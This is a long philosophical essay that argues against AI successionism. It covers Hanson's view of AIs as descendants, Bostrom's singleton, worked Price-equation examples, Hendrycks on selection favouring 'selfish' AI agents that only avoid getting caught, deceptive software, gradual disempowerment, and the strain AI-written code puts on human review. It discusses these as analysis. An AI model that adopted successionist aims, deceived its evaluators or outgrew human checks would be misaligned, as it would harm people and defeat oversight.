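Cattle don't undermine the argument if the future belongs to whoever has the most of what matters. But that principle has strange results among humans. In the World Happiness Report for 2025, people in Finland rated their lives at 7.7 out of 10 on average, and people in Afghanistan rated theirs at 1.4, yet nobody concludes that the Finns should inherit Afghanistan. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described an extreme case, a "utility monster" that gains more from eating people than they lose. If people ought to maximise total happiness, they ought to let it eat them.

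In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) says he no longer believes in succession. He grants that machines will surpass humans in almost every ability, but calls the step from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos" a non sequitur. People have made superior machines for generations, and nobody thinks a telescope has a right to the observatory because it outperforms the human eye.

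A successionist can fairly answer that humans don't own the future either. Sutton warned Patel against the feeling that "we are here first" and should always have things our way. This is a good objection to reserving every galaxy for humans, but it doesn't weaken a person's claim to keep living in her own house, because that claim never depended on her being the best possible occupant.

Vox reports that Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asks whether we should pass the flame to a carrier that could take it further. This image, his favourite, also counts against replacing humanity, because a torch doesn't go out when it lights another one.

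There would be enough room for both people and machines. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so machines could leave the whole planet to people and still collect almost all of the energy in this solar system alone. A strict maximiser would still want Earth's share, but anyone else would probably think it a small gain compared with eight billion lives. An article from the research group Forethought proposes such a division, in which current human values govern the surrounding region of space while AIs use distant places to produce as much value as possible.

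Torres thinks coexistence is "totally implausible" because posthumans would have no use for ordinary people, who would be taking up resources. Posthumans might still keep people for the same reasons that people care for old parents and preserve national parks. But humans have driven many harmless species to extinction, so the worry is serious. If humans couldn't rely on posthumans to honor an agreement to coexist, that would be a reason not to build such machines, but it wouldn't show that the machines ought to replace humanity.

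### A family of happier strangers

Panickssery says she would not kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. Suppose there are four people in the family, each with a well-being of 7 out of 10, and four strangers would each have 9. The total would rise from 28 to 36. One explanation of her refusal is that she gives her family extra weight, and she would not need much, since a weight of 1.3 is enough to tip the balance. But if a million strangers were waiting, she would need to count each relative more than

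(1,000,000 × 9) / 28 ≈ 321,000

times as much as a stranger. Few people love their relatives by that margin, yet most would still refuse. The better explanation is that killing the family would wrong them, and that the strangers' happiness wouldn't make it up to them. Tsiolkovsky's gardener made the same mistake when he treated living creatures as places for good feelings to occur.

Successionists can also argue for replacing humanity without killing anyone. Panickssery imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. Nobody dies early, and the chimpanzees who are never born can't complain. But the takeover still wrongs the living chimpanzees, because the llamas had no right to take away their ability to have children.

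If everyone freely agreed to have no more children and leave the world to machines, there would be no killing or force to object to, and partiality would not be an objection if the people concerned had decided not to exercise it. Something may still be lost, however. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine learning that humanity had become infertile. He thought that people would lose interest in much of what they now do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, because its value to them depends on there being later people. Conscious machines might take over some of the role of those later people if they wanted to continue the work, though they would not need a cure for cancer.

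Few people deny that universal consent would make a large difference. Successionists don't have it, and it is hard to see how they could get it from eight billion people. Panickssery also makes an exception that her opponents could accept, which is that she thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if extinction were almost certain anyway. This exception does not justify hastening extinction.

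### Are AIs our descendants?

If AIs were humanity's descendants, partiality might be a reason to favour them. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026) that they literally are. He says that evolved things are reliably wary of rivals who exist at the same time, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks future AIs count as descendants, and that people should therefore indulge them.

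The argument depends on a general theory of selection, in which DNA is only one case. If a thing tends to cause similar things that share this tendency, those later things are its descendants. When people influence others to behave as they do, the others become their cultural descendants. Hanson accepts the odd implication that if someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, those pebbles are technically descendants, though poor ones, because they inherit little and soon stop. A novel that inspires similar novels has better descendants. The descendants most worth indulging, in his view, inherit many features, need support, do little harm to other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to meet these criteria well, because they are already absorbing as much of human culture as they can.

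One of Hanson's readers objected that biologists use "descendant" for offspring. Hanson may define a technical term as he likes, but he cannot assume that people's feelings about descendants extend to everything his definition covers. Parents evolved to care for babies, not for everything that resembles them because of something they did. Some novelists have sued their imitators. If a con man picked up a rich man's opinions, phrasing and signature by studying his letters, the rich man's children would still object to his claiming a share of the inheritance.

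Adoption is better evidence for Hanson's view. An adopted daughter inherits her parents' language, habits and stories but not their genes, and they rightly regard her as their own. So culture can be enough to make someone a descendant. But her parents chose her and brought her up, and no one thinks that adopting her gave them a reason to disinherit her brothers. By Hanson's standard, an AI that displaced human children would be a less worthy descendant, because it would harm other descendants. It would also be a rival to the people it displaced, since they would be alive at the same time.

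It is also uncertain how much culture a successor would inherit. Today's language models learn mainly from human writing, but Sutton expects future AI to learn from its own experience instead. He reminded Patel that AlphaZero, which learned to play Go without human games, was better than AlphaGo, which had started from them. If he is right about minds in general, the most capable successors may be those that inherit the least from us, and Hanson's claim that they are our descendants would weaken as they improved.

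Sutton himself told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate them or to be horrified. If we choose whether to see AIs as kin, their kinship can't be our reason for that choice. Even if they were clearly our kin, that would do little to settle whether we should welcome them as successors. As Patel pointed out, the Nazis were human, and nobody would want to hand the future to them.

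### The dispute since 2025

In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended for Vox, on condition that she name no one she quoted except the keynote speakers. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. In his own talk, Faggella contrasted moral aspirations tied "eternally to 23 chromosomes" with what he called the cosmic questions.

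Over drinks, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a large AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in the machines because developers had trained them on human text. By that standard, the human spirit would also survive in a library after everyone had died.

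Samuel calls successionism highly influential, and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks close to the American government attended. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, as Carson's presence shows. Samuel's stronger evidence is that the investor Marc Andreessen listed thinkers from effective accelerationism among his "patron saints", and that Garry Tan, who heads the start-up programme Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. But people may support Verdon's movement because they want faster technological progress, even if they don't want a world without humans.

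On 5 October 2026 Musk, whom Page had once accused of favouring his own species, posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) collects the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that people were building a successor species. They may be right, but Musk didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards. Altman used the same phrase in 2017 for a fate he hoped humans could avoid by merging with machines. A real bootloader stays on the disk and runs again whenever the computer restarts, so the metaphor doesn't imply that humanity must be eliminated.

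The day after Musk's post, Torres (2026) objected to the label itself in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, arguing that it makes one faction look like the whole problem. Successionists would let independent machines displace humanity "like an invasive species", while many of their opponents in Silicon Valley want to become posthuman themselves through uploading or enhancement. According to Torres, both plans would end with no biological humans, and the two sides disagree only about which kind of extinction to prefer.

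A person can reject AI successors and still support a future without ordinary people. The investor Peter Thiel is hard to place for this reason. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interview in which Thiel hesitated at length when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He eventually said yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

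Torres goes too far in counting nearly everyone who favours transformation as a supporter of extinction. One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploads might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say that the species should die out, and infers the danger from what posthumans would be likely to do. But an engineer who builds a motorway can predict that people will die on it without wanting them to. If Torres's prediction is right, Amodei's hopes are dangerous, but that does not make him a supporter of extinction.

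The distinction the label marks is also worth keeping. Panickssery would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, with no moment at which anyone was replaced. She is even unsure whether she would refuse to edit herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant if she could reflect on every step. The end point might be as strange as any machine, but she cares whether the people along the way had lives of their own and agreed to the changes. The llama example fails both tests for the chimpanzees' children.

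### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit explains the appeal of successionism without asking whether it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad that machines may make their skills pointless, or want to be on the winning side of history. Kulveit thinks that such tensions make people favour any story that relieves them, and successionism relieves several at once. If humans are cruel apes, and the machines are our morally superior children and are coming anyway, then builders who felt like villains can feel like heroes.

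This seems plausible, though Kulveit offers examples rather than measurements. He does not test, for instance, whether anxious engineers are more likely than calm ones to become successionists. One reader complained that Kulveit was psychologising his opponents, and that someone could write much the same article about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of belief in AI doom and had made notes on it.

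Even if Kulveit is right about every motive, his theory does not show whether machines should succeed us. A medical researcher may believe in her vaccine because she longs to be a hero, but only a trial can show whether it works. The theory does weaken the evidence from popularity. If an idea would spread among AI researchers equally well whether it was true or false, its popularity among them is no reason to believe or disbelieve it. Kulveit thinks successionism is both false and dangerous, and he puts his arguments against it in a separate appendix.

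One objection to successionists is that they defend the modest claim that some form of succession might someday be good, then treat it as support for whichever form is likely to happen if nobody intervenes. This objection would be just as strong if every successionist had reached the view calmly and against their own interests. Their critics have motives too, since anyone who dreads becoming obsolete would like to believe that nothing could deserve to replace them.

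## Whether deliberate control can survive competition

Sutton's case for succession began from the fact that nobody decides for all of humanity how the world should run. If that remains true, arguments about which minds should inherit the future may have little effect on which ones do. People who steer their development towards what they value will have rivals who care only about growing, and those rivals may outgrow them. Deliberate control therefore requires skilful designers whose choices can last even when others choose differently.

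### Bostrom's joyless workers

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom described how competition could defeat such choices. He imagined a society of uploaded minds that can copy themselves and exchange parts. An upload might buy a specialist's module to replace her own slow arithmetic, then do the same for her memory and planning. Each purchase makes her more productive, and anyone who refuses falls behind. The most successful workers end up as collections of modules that pass data to one another, and perhaps no such collection is conscious.

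In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life enjoyable. Jokes, music and dancing take time that a rival can spend working. These pleasures may have evolved because they showed potential mates or allies that someone was healthy and clever. A mind that can show an employer its records has less need to prove itself in these ways.

Neither scenario is a forecast. If consciousness comes with any sufficiently capable mind, competition can't remove it. Cheerful workers may also be better workers, but natural selection does not favour joy for its own sake, so joy would survive only as long as it was useful or someone protected it.

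Bostrom argued that if joyless minds do have the advantage, only a *singleton* could stop them from taking over in the long run. A singleton is a world order with one highest-level decision-maker that can prevent threats to its rule. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. A single country could ban joyless workers, but countries that allowed them would grow faster and eventually matter more. A singleton could instead tax joyless work and subsidise other activities until the joyless no longer had an advantage, but it would also have the power to make its own mistakes permanent.

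### How fast a value can disappear

The American population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that helps to show how strong such pressures are:

mean fitness × change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Here *z* is how much of a trait an individual has, and *w* is its fitness, the number of descendants it leaves. Δ*z* is the difference between the individual's trait and the average among its descendants. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures selection and is negative when individuals with more of the trait leave fewer descendants. The other term, an average over the whole population, measures altered transmission, which includes mutation, teaching, persuasion and deliberate redesign. The equation only accounts for change, so it applies to wealth or software as well as to genes, but it doesn't predict which traits will be fit.

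Suppose that people who value music and friendship own 90 per cent of the world's wealth. They spend some of it on these things, so their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year, while their single-minded rivals' wealth grows by 3 per cent. Let *z* be 1 for wealth that belongs to the music lovers and 0 for the rest, and let *w* be the factor by which wealth grows in a year. If nobody changes their mind, the transmission term is zero, and the selection term in the first year is

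0.9 × 0.1 × (1.02 − 1.03) = −0.0009.

Dividing by the mean fitness, 1.021, gives a fall of about 0.09 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice. But after *t* years the ratio of the music lovers' wealth to their rivals' is

9 × (1.02 / 1.03)^*t*.

Their share falls to half after about 225 years and to 1 per cent after about 696 years. A large majority therefore only delays the loss of a value.

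Persuasion can provide that protection. If the owners of a fraction *c* of the rivals' wealth convert each year, the transmission term is 0.1 × 1.03 × *c*, which cancels the initial loss when *c* is about 0.9 per cent. The required rate falls as the music lovers' share falls, so a constant conversion rate of 0.5 per cent would stop the decline at a little over half. But the music lovers' initial losses would roughly double if only 0.1 per cent of their wealth passed each year to heirs who didn't care for music. A tax of just under 1 per cent a year on the rivals' wealth could also work, by bringing their growth down to 2 per cent, provided that they had nowhere to move it.

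The example assumes that the value causes the slower growth and that the gap lasts for seven centuries. Friendship might make people more productive, or the rivals might quarrel. The example also treats a share of wealth as a share of power. After 696 years the music lovers would own nearly a million times as much as at the start, so they would be a very rich minority. Their safety would depend on whether the rivals respected their property.

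Growth on Earth would also reach a limit first. If energy use rose in step with wealth, about 310 years of growth at 3 per cent a year would take humanity from today's 18 trillion watts to more than all the sunlight that reaches the planet. The rivals would then have to stop growing, take resources from others or go into space.

### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how selection might affect space colonists. In his model, colonists send "seeds" to distant "oases", such as stars. A seed that lands at an unoccupied oasis grows into a colony that launches its own seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it.

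Suppose a colony at the frontier launches 1,000 seeds, each with a 1 in 500 chance of founding a new colony. It will have two successors on average. A colony that launched only 500 seeds, but did so earlier, would have one successor on average, and that successor would arrive sooner. After many generations, the descendants of the colony that launched earlier will be farther out. Colonists can keep launching fewer seeds sooner until each frontier colony leaves only one successor on average.

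By that stage the colonists at the front have put everything they can into speed. A colony that paused to build concert halls would fall behind and find the next oases taken. Hanson concludes that selection should make frontier colonists "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Most of the colonised region would eventually lie behind the front. But he expects colonists there to keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the others instead of building lasting civilisations.

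This conclusion assumes that colonies differ in their values, act independently and have had enough time for selection to work. Hanson admits that he did not carefully model coordination among colonies, or slower waves of colonists with other preferences. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that whether the frontier is rapacious depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

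The number of generations also matters, because selection needs repeated rounds of competition. Colonists who crossed a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of ten light years would go through 10,000 generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that long-range colonisation needs few generations, since a probe can fly straight to a distant galaxy. Selection would then have far fewer rounds in which to act. However, the paper acknowledges that its authors' earlier model did not optimise for speed, and that competition might lead colonists to behave differently.

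### Expanding first and enjoying later

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, made a more fundamental objection in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start to colonise space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives, and the Locusts only want to spread. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast, because they could behave like Locusts until they had claimed the most distant galaxies they could reach, and only then start creating happy lives.

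The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. These would take up little room compared with the astronomical and engineering data that any probe needs, and Shulman suggested that they might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, a gap that would matter far less than ordinary accidents.

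In the worked example, the music lovers could likewise stop spending on music and grow at 3 per cent. Growth would then no longer select against their value, because patient people with any long-term aim would behave alike. For this to work, several conditions must hold:

- *An end to the race.* The expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. In an endless universe, even a trillionth would eventually decide the outcome.
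- *Faithful copying.* The probes must still want happiness when they arrive. Computers can compare copies and correct errors, so their goals could be much more stable than genes.
- *Cheap defence.* If Locusts can seize a settled galaxy, the Eudaimonians must go on arming instead of enjoying it.
- *An early start.* Patience does not recover territory that others have already claimed.

The reply also works better for some values than for others. A civilisation that wants a universe full of music can postpone the music until it has won, but one that believes slavery is wrong cannot keep slaves in the meantime without giving up the value it meant to protect. If the quickest way to expand uses miserable workers, a civilisation that refuses to create them will expand more slowly than one willing to do so, however patient it is.

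Waiting is also harder on people than on unconscious probes, which lose nothing by waiting a billion years. In the 696 years of the example, 25 generations of music lovers would live and die. Fedorov's complaint about progress applies to them, because later people would enjoy what they had given up. If the probes' instructions were fixed at launch, nobody could correct a mistake, although Shulman allowed for probes that obey later orders.

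### Is a singleton the only way out?

Farming supports more people on the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farmers tended to win fights with foragers over territory, even though early farmers had worse diets and more disease. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi cites the shift to farming as a change that nobody chose, and uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition produces a world that almost no one would have chosen.

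Assadi gives three conditions, any one of which could prevent such a future. One is Bostrom's world government. Another is strong coordination among separate states, as in the ozone agreement. That agreement was easier than most because manufacturers could make affordable substitutes for the banned gases. States that gave up joyless workers might be giving up the basis of their power, so each would want proof that the others had done the same.

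The remaining condition is a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a community ignore its competitors. This advantage would protect a tyranny just as effectively as a community of musicians. In North Korea, for example, artillery, nuclear weapons and Chinese support have kept the regime in place for more than seventy years, even though the Bank of Korea estimates that average income there is about a thirtieth of South Korea's.

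Bostrom's "only" is therefore too strong, unless one counts every effective agreement as a singleton. But a person still needs some confidence in at least one of these conditions to be confident that humanity will choose its future. Suppose someone gives each condition a 60 per cent chance of holding if the others fail. The chance that none holds is then

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064.

If competition always wins when all three are absent, the risk of an evolutionary future is at least 6.4 per cent. If each of the three has a 30 per cent chance, the risk is at least 34 per cent. The true risk could be higher, because a world government might be able to control competition but choose not to.

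The danger may be greater than it looks today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than coal, at some cost to their economies, and no competitor has overrun them for it. Assadi suggests that this freedom may be temporary. Most societies are now rich enough to afford inefficient choices, and technology changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the institutions that suit it. If growth and invention slow down, selection could end that freedom. On the other hand, artificial minds that don't age might preserve a society's aims far better than books and heirs do, and people could reset those minds if they drifted.

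### Natural selection among AIs

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this kind of selection will shape artificial minds long before anyone colonises space. AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection that Brey illustrated with wolves, because companies build different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy the ones that sell.

The next step in the argument is that less scrupulous variants will spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus illegal ones, so it will sometimes earn more and never needs to earn less, and rivals copy it. Hendrycks calls such an agent "selfish", meaning that it behaves in ways that spread its own kind at others' expense, whether or not it intends anything.

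Competition can also lead people to take risks that they would all rather avoid. Hendrycks imagines commanders who expect certain defeat unless they give AI weapons more autonomy, which carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them. A commander might reasonably accept that risk. If both sides accept it, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 per cent, and one side may still lose the war.

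However, the conditions for natural selection are easy to meet, and meeting them doesn't make something dangerous. Hendrycks notes that web browsers meet them too. Browsers have mostly become faster and safer because users preferred faster, safer ones. The important question, in Price's terms, is whether selfishness covaries positively with success.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and usually prefer docile ones, and customers may also prefer obedient software, even in a ruthless market. Boudry still holds that selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in carbon-based life (*Why AI Is Not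 About to Go Feral*, Quillette, 2026).

Domestication is a good model as long as people can see the trait they are selecting and control reproduction. Dog breeders can tell when a dog bites, but a buyer who can't tell when software deceives will select for software that seems honest, and some buyers may be in that position. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests, and sold about 11 million of them before the deception came to light. People can also lose control over reproduction. Dingoes probably descend from domestic dogs, and Australians maintain a fence more than 5,000 kilometres long to keep them away from sheep.

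Hendrycks replies more broadly that a breeder under competitive pressure isn't really free to choose. If a company must pick the most profitable system or go bankrupt, calling the choice artificial selection makes little difference. This is true of some companies, but not in every market. Airlines compete fiercely, yet none can gain a lasting advantage by skipping safety checks, because regulators ground aircraft that haven't had them. Such rules change which products are fit. Bostrom wanted a singleton to do this, but governments have done it in aviation without one.

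Hendrycks recommends such rules for AI, along with tools for inspecting models and an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and humans that would oppose any system trying to seize power. The coalition would fail if one system became stronger than all the rest combined. Even if it succeeded, people would still have to prevent its AI members from joining forces against them, and Hendrycks acknowledges that humans may have little to offer the AIs as partners.

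### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think people could lose control even if no AI ever sought power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because these systems can't run without people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People can bargain when others need their cooperation, even if they have no vote.

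If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, people lose the influence that comes from being needed for it. A firm that insists on human managers loses customers to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can spend their profits on changing its laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each loss would make the next harder to resist, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" to stop the process.

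People could grow richer for a long time while losing control of the economy. If the economy grew tenfold while the share of income going to people fell from 100 per cent to 20, they would be twice as rich but direct only a fifth of economic activity. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. It becomes *absolute* if people can no longer meet their basic needs. If AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and food and housing became three times as expensive, those who spent all their income on food and housing would be worse off even though their income had doubled.

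Oil states offer a partial test of the argument about taxes. Kuwait's government gets most of its revenue from oil and pays generous benefits to citizens, but the emir suspended much of the elected parliament's role in 2024. Norway also has a lot of oil and is still one of the most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens that helped create them, if people secure them in time. The test is only partial because both countries still need human police officers, and a state with AI police might not.

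Pensioners also keep much influence without working, because they vote and own property. This counts against the idea that power depends only on labour. But workers have reason to support pensioners because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI companies would have no such reason to support people who don't work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one for assuming that AI will improve without interruption while people lose power. Wars, shortages or a political backlash could interrupt this trend. The criticism weakens any forecast that disempowerment will happen, but it does not refute the mechanism. An interruption only gives people time, which they would have to use to protect human influence in ways that do not depend on human labour.

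### Does AI development pass the three tests?

The three tests of intentional evolution are foresight, purpose and correction. The companies that build AI act on purpose, and their systems increasingly help to make the next generation. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure covers work under human supervision. It is self-reported, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

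People could still be in control even if the figure were high, just as a wheat breeder can leave most of the crossing to assistants and still decide which plants to keep. Better measures of control would be how often staff reject Claude's proposals and whether they would notice a flaw planted in one as a test.

Foresight about the direction of AI is weak. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures from a paper that Anthropic published in June. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI makes companies of 100 people as productive as companies of 10,000 or more, while humans still control the direction. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without people. Anthropic deserves credit for saying that it considers all three possible, but this means it does not yet foresee even the outline of the outcome.

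Competition also puts pressure on correction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at the company. Another headline gives a different share, but the problem is the same at either figure. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 80 for writing code and 20 for checking it. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, 20 of them for checking. Even if writing were instant, the project would still take 20 hours, so a company that wants to go faster must check less or let AI do the checking. A rival that does either gains time, and any harm may not appear until several generations of models later.

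The June paper called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Dario Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, writing that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

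These proposals suggest that Amodei thinks a single company cannot set the pace. They do not show that competition makes restraint impossible, since one company acted without waiting and a rival agreed to follow. By the three tests, AI developers have a clear purpose and little foresight, and each can correct only its own models. An evaluator may persuade one company to withdraw a dangerous model, but a competitor can still release a similar one the following month.

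## Whether one generation may decide for later ones

If people gain lasting control over what future minds are like, those who make the choices will mostly not live with the results. C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, objected to this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). The last of its three lectures attacks the idea that humanity can take charge of its own nature.

### Lewis's planners

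Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature is really a power of some people over others. His examples were the aeroplane, the radio and the contraceptive. A passenger who buys a plane ticket gains no power of his own over the air, since the owners can refuse to carry him and an enemy can bomb him from above. Lewis then applied the argument to generations. A generation that could breed and educate its descendants exactly as it pleased would leave them weaker than itself, however good their machines, because it would have decided in advance how they used them. If the thirtieth century were the first to manage this, the few hundred planners who ruled that century would also rule every later one.

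This is not true of every power over descendants. Parents who teach a girl to read shape her profoundly, but she can then read books they would have hated. Lewis's conclusion depends on the planners deciding how their descendants use what they inherit, so it is much more convincing when the planners choose values than when they choose abilities.

His other argument is about the planners' motives. Older teachers passed on a morality that they thought bound them too. Lewis called it the Tao, after the Chinese word for the Way, and gave examples from Egypt, Babylon, China and elsewhere in an appendix. The planners would instead treat conscience as a product. They could not appeal to duty when deciding whether their descendants should have a sense of duty, because duty itself would be in question. Once they had explained away every judgement that something is good, they would have only their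 impulses left, which Lewis traced to natural causes such as heredity, digestion and the weather. He concluded that the planners' supposed conquest of nature would leave everyone subject to those natural impulses.

But people can still act on a value that they have the power to change. A mother who could take a drug to stop loving her son would refuse it because she loves him, and planners who care about kindness could likewise pass it on because they care about it. Lewis is right only about planners who have come to think that all values are equally arbitrary. Their treatment of their descendants would depend on whether they happened to feel benevolent.

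Lewis accepted moral changes that people make from within a tradition. Abolitionists made such a change when they used the Golden Rule to argue against slavery. These changes are possible only if descendants can disagree with their ancestors.

### Upbringing and design

Parents also shape children without their consent, so anyone who objects to designing people has to explain why upbringing is acceptable. Part of Lewis's explanation was that upbringing seldom works as planned. John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no inclination towards poetry, and Lewis was grateful to the mothers, nurses and children who stubbornly ignored such plans. But this is a poor defence of upbringing, because good parents' influence would be no more objectionable if it worked as they intended.

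The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that a teenager can dispute how her parents raised her and reject what they taught, but she cannot reject a gene they chose before her birth. If she learns that they designed her for a purpose, he thought, she may no longer see herself as the sole author of her life or as their equal. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can presume that the child would agree.

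Habermas's argument requires a sharper line between upbringing and genes than there is. Absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison, rarely develops in people who start music after early childhood. If one couple gives their daughter this ability through early lessons and another couple does it by editing an embryo, neither girl has agreed to it and neither can undo it, but both can give up music at fifteen. It is hard to see why only the second girl has a complaint. Either would have a serious complaint if her parents had given her a compulsion to practise, or a wish to please them that she could never question. Habermas was right to worry about people who cannot refuse what others planned for them, but schools and drugs might also produce such people.

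The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas wanted to protect this ability in humanity as a whole. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that technology had given people the power to end or transform the species, and that they therefore have a duty to preserve genuine human life, including the ability to take responsibility for one's actions. His model was the parent of a newborn, who has almost total power over the child but should use it to raise an independent person. Ordinary upbringing meets this standard, but a programme to produce people who could never judge their makers would not, even if those people were happy.

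Jonas tried to derive the duty to leave later people able to decide from facts about living things, and so faced Hume's objection that an "ought" does not follow from an "is". The duty can be defended without that derivation, since anyone who wants later people to decide well has a reason to leave them able to do so. His rule of thumb, to give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones when everything is at stake, is less reliable because it is little help when each option has a gloomy forecast. People might ruin future minds by redesigning them or by leaving competition to shape them.

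### People who would not otherwise exist

Suppose a couple has ten embryos and implants the one with the best genetic score for cheerfulness. If their daughter later objects, they can reply that a different choice would have given them a different child. Unless her life is so bad that she would rather not have had it, they have not made her worse off. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. It also applies to whole populations, because a policy that changes who has children together, or even when, changes which people come to exist. After a few centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without the policy, so nobody could say it had left them worse off.

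This has an odd result for the comparison with upbringing. A son whose parents bullied him into studying law can complain, since he would have existed anyway. A girl whose parents edited a gene in the embryo she grew from can probably complain too. But someone whose ancestors bred her line for obedience over ten generations apparently cannot, although they interfered far more than either set of parents.

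A case that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1982 shows that people can have a complaint about how others treated them even if they are no worse off than they would have been. A couple who would otherwise have no child accept money to have one who will be a slave. The child's life is worth living, and he would not have existed without the contract, yet his parents plainly wrong him by making him someone else's property. Jonas's duty also avoids the objection that later people would not otherwise have existed, because it concerns what kind of beings there will be, not harm to particular individuals.

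### Eugenics with and without coercion

In the twentieth century, governments tried to shape later generations by deciding who could have children. Germany's programme was the largest, but California sterilised more than 20,000 people as "feeble-minded" and did not repeal its law until 1979, according to the online magazine Seen & Unseen. Oregon repealed its law in 1983.

The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, opposed this kind of eugenics. He told a eugenics congress in 1932 that nobody could judge people's genes fairly while they lived in such unequal conditions. Like Tsiolkovsky, he wanted the most gifted to have more descendants, but he proposed relying on volunteers. In *Out of the Night* (1935) he suggested that women could choose to conceive with sperm from outstanding men. He thought that within a century or two most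 people could have the innate quality of Newton, Beethoven, Lenin or Marx. He sent the plan to Stalin, who rejected it. In later versions Muller dropped Lenin and Marx from his examples, so his view of whom the programme should imitate changed within his own lifetime.

Julian Huxley supported Muller's plan and, as Seen & Unseen reports, told a symposium in 1962 that "Our present civilization is becoming dysgenic", meaning that its genetic quality was falling. He had not always insisted on consent. In the 1930s he suggested that long unemployment should be a ground for sterilisation, or at least that the unemployed should receive relief only if they had no more children. People who needed relief to eat could hardly have accepted that condition freely, so eugenists who controlled what people needed could limit births without using force.

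Liberal defenders of enhancement say their proposals differ from both kinds. *From Chance to Choice* (2000), by Buchanan and three colleagues, and Nicholas Agar's *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) put the interests and freedom of individuals before the quality of the population. Agar would let parents choose enhancements according to their own ideals, as long as they did not narrow the child's choice of how to live. Geneticists also know far more than they did in 1935.

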